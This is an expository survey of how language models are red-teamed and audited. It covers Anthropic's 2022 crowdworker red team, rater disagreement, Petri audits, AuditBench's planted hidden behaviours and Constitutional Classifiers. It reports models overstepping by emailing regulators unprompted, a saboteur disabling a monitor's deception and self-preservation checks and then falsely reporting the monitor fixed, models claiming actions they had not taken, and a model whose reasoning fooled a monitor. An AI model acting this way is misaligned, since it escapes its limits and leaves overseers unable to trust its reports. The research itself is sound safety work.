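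Automatic monitors had trouble with the same question. One that Anthropic tested afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning would have hurt detection in the research system's case, since the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it.

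The classifiers that block hacking requests in Anthropic's public products would have stopped all three of the original incidents within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), because the exercise itself asks for an attack. But blocking the whole exercise would make it impossible to measure hacking ability. Cutting off internet access would have protected outsiders and let the exercise continue, but it wouldn't have made the models' behavior any less reckless.

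Researchers rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation to test whether newer models are less reckless. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. A check of the environment would record the same harmful action whether the model had correctly recognised a test or wrongly concluded that it was in one.

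## Crowdworkers at Anthropic, 2022: people as the oracle and what they cost

Most of the checks described so far use people only at the end, to confirm what a program has flagged. In Anthropic's 2022 red team, people wrote the attacks, compared the replies and decided whether each attack had worked. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the 38,961 attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, with unusually full details of who did the work, what they earned and how often they disagreed. People who judge harmful replies still disagree in much the same way, though the models tested are now outdated.

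### What the red team did

The team consisted of 324 people in the United States. Of these, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. Ganguli and colleagues asked them to talk to a chatbot and "make the AI behave badly", while being creative, avoiding obvious profanity and keeping to one topic per conversation. The researchers deliberately did not define harm, which they considered complex and subjective, and left each worker to judge it.

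At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. After the conversation, which usually lasted one to four turns, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By these ratings, about 35% of the attacks succeeded.

Each worker faced one of four types of model without knowing which:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to make it act as a chatbot;
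- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 replies and showed the two that a separate preference model scored as least harmful;
- a model that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had trained to write replies the preference model scored well.

Each type of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The preference model learned what counts as harmful from the workers' choices between pairs of replies. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, were on the largest prompted model, because the researchers needed those choices for training.

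The main finding was that only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. This trend appears in the preference model's scores but not in the workers' own ratings, which show no clear trend with size for any type of model. Since the RLHF models had been trained to earn high scores from a preference model, a high score is weak evidence that they had become safer. The workers' ratings may also have been too crude to reflect a real improvement.

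The rejection-sampling models, which amount to a chatbot behind a filter, were especially hard to attack by both measures. This partly supports the filter objection. But the filter was trained on the red team's choices, so it could not have replaced the search that produced them. It also made the chatbot evasive and required generating 16 replies for every turn. The largest RLHF model scored equally well without the extra replies.

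A large team can still miss some kinds of attack. About 50 of the workers wrote 80% of the attacks, and nobody asked for malicious code. Anthropic staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they told it to enter "4chan mode", named after a web forum known for such posts. The published attacks include no attacks of this type.

### How often the reviewers agreed

To check whether others would agree with the attackers' ratings, Ganguli and colleagues drew 1,000 transcripts, half from the largest prompted model and half from the largest RLHF model. Three reviewers from Upwork rated each transcript on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It has the same formula as the error-consistency measure for pairs of judges but counts matching ratings.

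On the five-point scale, kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and everything else as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. The researchers call this poor to fair agreement.

If two people each call 35% of attacks successful, as the attackers did, they would agree on 54.5% of attacks by chance (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 then means that they agree on about 77%. When one person calls an attack successful, the other agrees only about two-thirds of the time, or about 71% of the time if kappa is 0.55.

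Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a check in which raters agreed 85.2% of the time on whether a text was coherent, but kappa was just 0.24. Almost all the texts were coherent, so raters who labelled nearly everything "coherent" would have agreed about 80% of the time anyway. Harm is rare in many tests too, so a low kappa there may reflect that rarity as much as real disagreement.

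A written definition of harm doesn't necessarily make reviewers agree much more. For *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), four researchers labelled 100 replies in a single session, using the same list of harms. Their agreement was 0.83, which appears to be the share of matching labels. They judged about 70% of the replies harmful, so 58% of labels would have matched by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.6. That is only slightly higher than for Anthropic's reviewers, who had no definition, though one set of replies may have been harder to judge.

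Few red teams collect such figures. Of the 76 papers reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, 13 used human annotation. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

### What it costs to have a person decide

Software testers divide human oracle cost into the effort of writing checks and the effort of judging results. Barr and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this cost, both of which have counterparts in red teaming. Quantitative reduction means giving the tester fewer or shorter cases to judge, and qualitative reduction means making each case easier to understand.

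Removing duplicates is the simplest way to reduce the number of cases to review. Some of Anthropic's workers, who earned more by finishing more tasks, reused the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and a reviewer learns little from reading every version. Clustering extends this to attacks that are similar but not identical. Ganguli and colleagues mapped their attacks by content and found a group of 916 that tried to extract personal information. A reviewer could read 20 of those instead of all of them. But similar prompts can get very different replies, so a group may contain a harmful answer even if all 20 sampled replies are refusals.

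Shortening a test case is harder in red teaming than in software testing. Software testers often delete steps from a long test and run it again to see whether the program still fails. A computer can repeat this hundreds of times unaided if the failure is a crash, but if the failure is a harmful reply, someone has to judge the result of every deletion, and the reply may change between runs anyway. Summarizing the case avoids the reruns, but the summary may leave out the sentence that made the reply harmful.

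On the qualitative side, Barr and colleagues describe work by Afshan and colleagues, who used a language model to make random test strings more readable. People then judged the results faster and more accurately. Red teams can likewise prefer attacks in ordinary English to ones that contain gibberish. But unnatural inputs sometimes trigger failures that natural ones don't, so a team can instead keep the gibberish and show the reviewer the plain request next to it.

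The reviewer time needed to confirm one failure is the time per review divided by the classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. Halving the time per review therefore saves as much as doubling the precision. At five minutes a review, confirming a failure takes 25 minutes if one flagged case in five is real and 250 minutes if one in fifty is. At the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid on Upwork, that costs about $8 or $83. Having three people read every case triples both costs.

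People searching by hand find failures fairly cheaply. Anthropic's workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour and spent at most about 17 minutes per reported success. The crowdwork cost at least $60,000, or roughly $4.40 per reported success. Engineering and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people spent about 45 minutes each and made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. This also comes to about 17 minutes per success, although the task was different and the conversations were longer, with 6.7 exchanges on average and up to 26.

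These successes still need checking. If a second person spent five minutes on each one and rejected a third of them, each confirmed failure would take about 33 minutes of human time. With the same five-minute check, an automated search whose flags are right one time in fifty would use far more human time per failure than a manual search, even though the machine writes all the prompts. The automated search may still be worth running if it finds failures that people wouldn't think of.

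Sorting the replies with automatic evaluators first can reduce the time people spend reading them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* ran eight automatic evaluators on 1,040 replies that one of its authors had also labelled. All eight rejected 918 replies and accepted 10, and they disagreed on the other 112. The disputed replies included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator counted as successes, and most of the other nine were among the 10 that every evaluator accepted. At five minutes per reply, reading only the disputed replies would take about 14 minutes per success, compared with 108 minutes for reading everything.

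### The strain on the people who do it

Unlike content moderators, red teamers help produce the content they read. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this carries its own risks. A red teamer may have to write as a white supremacist would to find out whether a model will produce racist content. Some report guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, even though they know they are talking to a machine.

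Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment as a partial explanation. Participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner and showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Those who communicated with her only through text still reacted, but less strongly.

Anthropic's reviewers gave a much happier account. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average ratings were 0.31 for feeling upset, 0.24 for ashamed and 1.73 for attentive. One called the tasks "so fun". But these averages come from 49 responses by 15 people to an optional survey, which the researchers sent through the group's work chat. The averages may also leave out people who hated the work, since anyone could stop doing it.

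As precautions, the researchers had also given clear warnings, paid reviewers by the hour instead of by quota, and let them preview and skip transcripts. Attackers could avoid any topic they found upsetting. This rule is humane, but it leaves gaps in the testing if most people avoid the same topics. Child abuse and sexual exploitation were among the less common subjects in the reviewed sample.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on how red teaming affects the people who do it. One of the few studies, *AURA* (2024), interviewed red-teamers and found that success could make them feel worse, because they had caused the model to produce something harmful. One interviewee preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this".

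Automated attacks offer the same relief, but they leave people with more to read. When a better classifier cuts the reviewing time per confirmed failure from 250 minutes to 25, each hour of reviewing also contains ten times as much harmful material. Red teams that plan only for reviewing time will overlook this increase.

### Carelessness, missing knowledge and different values

Two people may disagree about a reply because one did not read it properly, because one lacks the knowledge to judge it, or because both understand it but differ about what is acceptable. Any of these could explain the contradictory labels in CommonClaim, a dataset of GPT-3's statements.

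In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings to examine the causes more closely. They had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

Carelessness was the easiest to detect. The researchers looked for raters who were often much faster than the median of two minutes per conversation, or who had given every conversation the same label. They removed 19 of the 123 raters on such grounds. Speed is the better sign of carelessness, since a person with very relaxed standards could honestly find all 350 conversations safe.

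Pay can encourage carelessness. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people involved in red teaming for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. One said crowdworkers "just want to hurry up and get paid". The report attributes such shortcuts more to low pay than to the workers themselves.

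Missing knowledge is harder to spot because the rater may not notice it, and more votes from people with the same gap won't help. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their workers could tell correct instructions for making methamphetamine from nonsense. The annotator for *What Counts as Attack Success?* had a similar problem. A rater who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible.

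Red teams need more than technical knowledge. Singh and colleagues distinguish expertise in AI, expertise in a field such as medicine, and cultural expertise, which includes knowing from experience what a particular group finds offensive. People in the field disagree about how much each matters. One interviewee complained that companies recruit testers "off the street", while others thought ordinary users would find problems that experts wouldn't.

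Aroyo and colleagues also had safety specialists label every conversation. The specialists disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. They rated 30% of all conversations unsafe when the crowd rated them safe, and the reverse was true of 4%. This looks like a gap in knowledge, since the specialists wrote the guidelines for such ratings, but they may also have applied a stricter standard. Part of the difference may come from the voting rule, because a conversation that 40% of the raters considered unsafe still counted as safe.

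The evidence on values is less clear than the dataset's purpose might suggest. Aroyo and colleagues compared how strongly people of the same racial or ethnic group agreed with each other. Latine raters agreed most by one measure, and White raters did by two others. These figures don't show whether the groups disagreed with one another. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

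In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), two people who knew the language and culture rated each set of replies to automated attacks. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.962 for the American sample but only 0.650 for the Indian sample, where one reviewer rated much more conservatively than the other. When the researchers lowered the minimum score for a successful attack from 4 to 3, kappa rose to 0.985. The two reviewers evidently saw nearly the same differences between replies but had different thresholds for success.

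A red team could test directly why raters disagree by asking them to rate some replies a second time, and then again after giving them any facts they had lacked. Disagreements caused by carelessness should usually disappear on the second rating, and those caused by missing knowledge should disappear once the raters have the facts. Any disagreement that remains is probably about values.

### Averaging the verdicts or asking whose standard applies

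The usual way to handle disagreement is to treat it as noise. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time, and with five people this rises to 94.2%. Majority voting works well for slips of attention, and it is cheaper than finding a perfect rater.

Majority voting works badly when a minority sees something that the majority doesn't. Suppose that 30% of people recognise a phrase as a slur. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it harmful about 22% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost never will. If the 30% are right, adding raters makes the verdict more stable but no more correct.

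Some researchers discard the disputed cases instead. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* excludes the 34 of its 300 texts that had no agreed label. Its automatic judge then matched the human consensus on 94.8% of the 97 texts available for comparison. That is a fair result for clear cases, but it leaves out the cases a judge would have most trouble with.

A red team can instead treat disagreement between reviewers as information about whose standard defines failure. Barr and colleagues mention a philosophical view on which a human oracle is always correct, because correctness is whatever the person judges it to be. On that view, two reviewers can contradict each other without either being wrong, and a red team has no single ground truth until it decides whose judgement counts.

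The better treatment depends partly on the harm. Singh and colleagues use a distinction from earlier research between "consentive" risks, such as leaking private information, where people agree on what the danger is, and "dissentive" risks, such as unfairness, where they don't. If reviewers disagree about whether a chatbot leaked a password, someone has probably made an error, and a majority vote or a closer look should settle it. But if they disagree about whether a joke is demeaning, a vote only shows which opinion was more common among the people the team hired.

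Holding reviewers to a written policy makes sense when the red team is testing whether a model follows that policy, but not when the team wants to discover harms the policy overlooks. One of Singh and colleagues' interviewees objected that telling crowdworkers what to consider harmful "erases their own values", which were a reason for hiring a varied group. But crowdworkers who aren't told what to look for may overlook known harms.

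Averaging therefore works well for carelessness but poorly when reviewers lack knowledge or have conflicting values. A lack of knowledge requires a more knowledgeable reviewer, and a conflict of values requires someone to make a decision, because more labelling won't resolve it. Until someone decides, a red team can at least report its success rate under more than one standard. In the 2026 study with 82 attempts, the rate is 63% if the 14 ambiguous replies count as failed attacks and 80% if they count as successful ones.

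## Models with planted faults, 2025–2026: measuring a search that has no detector

The workers in Anthropic's 2022 red team could notice harms that nobody had listed, but they had to write every attack themselves. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that gives most of this work to language models. Its users want to find any behaviour they would object to, including behaviour they haven't thought of, so they don't start with a classifier for one kind of harm. Since nobody has a complete list of a model's faults, the results of such a search can't show how much it missed. Researchers have therefore trained faults into models on purpose and counted how many an audit finds.

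### How Petri stages a test

A Petri audit starts with a seed instruction that describes in plain language what to test, such as whether a model would use blackmail to protect its goals. A model called the auditor turns the seed into a scenario by writing the target model's instructions, playing the user, inventing tools such as an email account, and making up their outputs. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript on several scales, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and people read the highest-scoring transcripts.

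The first Petri study ran 111 seeds on 14 models. On the overall score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.15, slightly better than GPT-5, and the worst models scored about 0.44. The scores can rank models but aren't failure rates, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which makes its score harder to interpret. Anthropic developed both Petri and the best-ranked model, and has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

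### Reports about clean water and sugar

In some scenes the target worked as an agent inside a fictional company. Its task was routine, such as summarising documents for a meeting, but the files contained evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it without being asked.

Anthropic had already seen whistleblowing in tests of Claude 4, and used Petri to investigate its causes. The researchers changed one feature of the scene at a time. Models blew the whistle less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and when the company's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. When the researchers replaced the wrongdoing with something explicitly harmless, some models still tried to report the company, even for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent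 harm.

A classifier for harmful text would probably have missed all of this, because a polite report of suspected misconduct contains nothing harmful. A program that watched the email account could have detected the report, but only if someone had thought to look for one, and it couldn't have determined whether sending it was wrong. Anthropic judged that current models generally shouldn't send such reports, because they often see only part of a situation and misunderstand it, and they could leak private information. It also accepts that these reports could in principle prevent serious harm, so another developer might reasonably decide differently. Reading the transcripts helped to settle what should count as a failure, much as the practitioners changed their criteria while grading outputs.

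The sugar case takes much less judgement, since hardly anyone wants a model to report sugar in candy, while people may disagree about whether it should report toxic waste. The comparison works as a metamorphic test, like the one on bail decisions, because the model should no longer act when the reason for acting is removed.

### Making the scenes more realistic

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to make such recognition less likely. A classifier checked each of the auditor's actions and sent back any that seemed implausible for rewriting, and the researchers revised the old seeds by hand. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the measured rate of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. The release also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181.

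As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. The transcripts suggested that some models missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more ordinary material. A lower score could therefore mean either that a model had declined to misbehave or that it had missed the opportunity.

Counting how often models say they are being tested also misses models that recognise a test without saying so. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) instead measured realism by showing a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit 50% of the time. In coding scenes that tempted the target to cheat, the judge chose the audit 4.6% of the time. When the auditor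 could borrow real system prompts, tool definitions and code, this rose to 32.8%, but the target didn't cheat significantly more or less often.

Using real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. These audits still fooled the judge almost 0% of the time, and rewriting the seed as well raised this only to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations in which users had asked for something harmful, so some situations evidently look like tests even when they aren't.

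Audits of newer models are harder to make realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each action, then had a copy of the target criticise them and pick the most realistic. The share of audits that passed as real rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

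The more realistic audits also found different faults. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes emailed a regulator when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to turn to. The realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns within the company instead. But in those audits Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, and Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't taken. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing for longer audits, they drew out more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic scenes. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* adds that the auditor improvises each scene, so even two runs of the same seed are hard to compare.

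### Planting faults to estimate how many remain

Software testers also wanted to know how many faults they had missed. *Software Quality* credits Harlan Mills of IBM with fault seeding, a method he described in 1972. One team member puts a known number of faults into a program, and the others search for as many faults as they can find.

Suppose the first person plants S faults. The others find s of them, along with n faults that nobody planted. If they find the same share of both kinds, and N is the number of unplanted faults in the program, then

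s/S = n/N, so N = nS/s.

If testers find 10 of 20 planted faults and 6 unplanted ones, the estimated total of unplanted faults is 6 × 20/10 = 12, which would leave 6 still in the program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, compares this to how biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

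The estimate depends on planted and natural faults being equally easy to find. If the testers find a share p of the planted faults and a share q of the natural ones, the estimate will be roughly q/p times the true number. Suppose they find half of the planted faults but only a quarter of the natural ones. If they found six natural faults, the program had 24, but the formula gives 12.

The formula also gives zero whenever the search finds no natural faults, however weak the search was. If a program has one natural fault and the testers have a 50% chance of finding it, the estimate is zero half the time.

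Planted faults give an AI audit an answer key, which a red team normally lacks. A judge only has to compare the auditor's guess with a known description. Counting natural faults is much harder, because someone has to decide which strange conversations show a fault and whether two of them show the same one. Anthropic's exercises and the AuditBench study report only s/S, the share of planted faults found, and don't estimate N.

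They also plant their faults in separate copies of a model. Software testers plant theirs in the program they intend to release, and *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* warns that some might be left in. Using copies avoids that risk, but the share of faults found in a specially trained copy may not apply to the model people will use.

### A hidden objective and three saboteurs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking as an objective and to conceal it when questioned. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

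People can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic repeated it with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which are meant to make a model's internal activity understandable. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same exercise while developing the agents.

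Another Anthropic agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, though a person had to read the many transcripts it marked as suspicious. If the same agent found seven natural faults in a released model, Mills's formula would give an estimate of ten natural faults in total. But ten planted faults are too few to measure the agent well, because an agent with a 50% chance of finding each fault would still find seven or more about 17% of the time.

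Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a real audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. When one of them had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, it disabled the checks for deception and self-preservation and reported that the monitor was working again. Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited the three saboteurs and two harmless models, using about 700 seeds. A researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

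The automated report and the average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had almost always scored the individual acts of sabotage correctly, but the two harmless models also behaved erratically, and averaging hid the difference between them and the other saboteurs. The researcher found those two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, so we can infer little from the result about a model that tries to avoid detection.

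### Fifty-six models with known secrets

Tests on one hidden objective or three saboteurs can't show which auditing tools work best in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model praises Anthropic researchers' work whatever its quality, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gets peppier as a conversation goes on.

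Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents about researchers discovering it. Many models admitted the behaviour too readily. The researchers report that those trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. They therefore trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two methods of preventing confession.

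The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. This rule is generous because a real auditor would also have to follow up to nine wrong guesses. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

In each run, the agent could use ordinary chat and one extra tool. Depending on the run, this tool let the agent force the first words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue text outside any conversation. In the assisted versions of these tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

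| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced first words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

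Petri's low rate is partly due to its standard seeds, which mostly stage high-stakes opportunities for sabotage that few of the 14 behaviours involve. Its results also varied by behaviour. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. It identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone.

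The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. The best tool, text continuation with a helper, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but its overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on the rest. By Mills's formula, finding six natural faults would imply about 12 in total at a 51.3% success rate and 27 at a 22.2% rate. No one knows which group, if either, better resembles a future model with a natural fault.

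### What a tool reveals and what the agent uses

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They gave a classifier the true description of the hidden behaviour and asked it whether a tool's output pointed to that behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because agents don't use the tools they have. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. When the agent could force the first words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The versions with a helper did better because the helper supplied variety that the agent didn't think of.

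A tool can also draw the agent away from a better approach. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it spent its questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

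Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An interpretability tool correctly pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The classifier in the separate test only had to recognise evidence for a known behaviour, which is much easier than guessing an unknown one. A test of the tool alone therefore overstates how much it would help a real auditor. More capable agents may narrow this gap.

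### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find, because training a model for one narrow purpose leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models and found signs of the training in their internal activity. Traces can also appear in a model's output, where finding them requires no access to its internals. In AuditBench, the agent asked the model that flatters Anthropic researchers to write users' messages. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent could work out the fault from that. A fault that emerges gradually from ordinary training might leave no such clue.

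Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri's team trained their models not to confess, whereas a natural habit such as flattery is often in plain view. Some planted behaviours may also appear too rarely for missing them to count as much of a failure. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used preregistered criteria to filter the AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B by how clearly they showed their planted behaviour, and tested seven. The main AuditBench results come from a different set of models, built on Llama 3.3, all of which showed their planted behaviour more than the original model did.

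The bias could therefore be in either direction, and it may change with details of the training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from models with planted behaviours depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the models.

AuditBench also acquired a fault that nobody had planted. After the first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had a model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for odd, unplanted behaviour. In 20.3% of them, the model under investigation had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. A mistake in the training data for the stronger method of preventing confessions had caused this. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. This natural fault was very easy to find once someone looked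 beyond the planted behaviours. The scan also flagged other oddities, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 further replies. Counting those as faults rather than chance would greatly change n in Mills's formula.

Researchers can avoid the question of whether planted faults resemble natural ones by testing a method on natural faults that someone has already found. An earlier search had found prompts that made a Qwen model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained a small part of the model on examples of each behaviour, expecting it to pick up an existing tendency faster than a new one. When they adjusted only 5% of the trainable weights, the model showed 64% as much false reporting as full training produced, and none of the other two behaviours. An auditor can use the method to confirm a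 suspected behaviour without having the prompt that triggers it, but still has to suspect that behaviour first. Known natural faults are also probably easier to find than the rest, because earlier searches found them.

The 1977 report also describes a method, proposed by M. Hyman, for estimating the total number of faults without planting any. Two people search the same program independently, and the first person's finds replace the planted faults. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 25, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 25/6, or about 83. Together they have found 39, so about 44 remain. Two red teams could do this with a language model if they agreed on what counts as the same fault.

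Hyman's method can be biased in either direction. If the two searchers use different techniques, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. If some faults are easier to find than others, both searchers find the easy ones and the estimate is too low. The underestimate is worse when two red teams rely on the same judge, because a fault that the judge always scores as harmless appears on neither list and doesn't affect the estimate.

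## Constitutional Classifiers, 2025: red teaming the filter itself

Even a developer with a good filter needs to know what gets past it. In 2025, Anthropic paid people to attack *Constitutional Classifiers*, a pair of filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Gopher search could not find its own classifier's misses because that classifier was also its oracle. Anthropic therefore needed a second oracle to judge the replies that got past its filters.

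### From written rules to a filter

The filters are language models trained on synthetic examples. Researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of rules for what to allow and what to forbid. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers varied these examples by translating and rewording them and by rewriting them in the style of known attacks. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples, which takes much less work than labelling thousands of statements by hand.

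Adding examples from the list of permitted topics made the filters more than 40% better at catching attacks, probably because the filters could then be stricter without raising more false alarms.

One classifier reads the user's input. The other reads Claude's reply as Claude writes it, so that users don't have to wait for a finished answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. By the end of training, the estimate at token k was the highest so far:

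pₖ = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₖ)),

where zⱼ is the raw score at token j and σ turns it into a probability. If the separate estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the classifier's estimate after the third token is 0.7. A brief false alarm therefore counts against the classifier at every later token in training. This matches its use, where one brief alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

A filter that stops a reply partway can act too late, and a count of blocked replies would miss this failure. In a test on about 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the text before the cut-off was already harmful.

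### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic ran its first programme through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. The programme received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 actively took part. Participants had ten forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. A report could earn up to $15,000, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may have been too high.

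None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six at that standard. When the researchers required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five, though the most successful participant answered six by combining several reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at the half-detail standard, and only four answered the hardest.

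One reported attack had seemed to succeed completely. The classifier had correctly flagged the replies, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would have missed the error.

This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which would make it useless as a product. The programme is therefore weaker evidence about a usable filter than the hours spent on it suggest.

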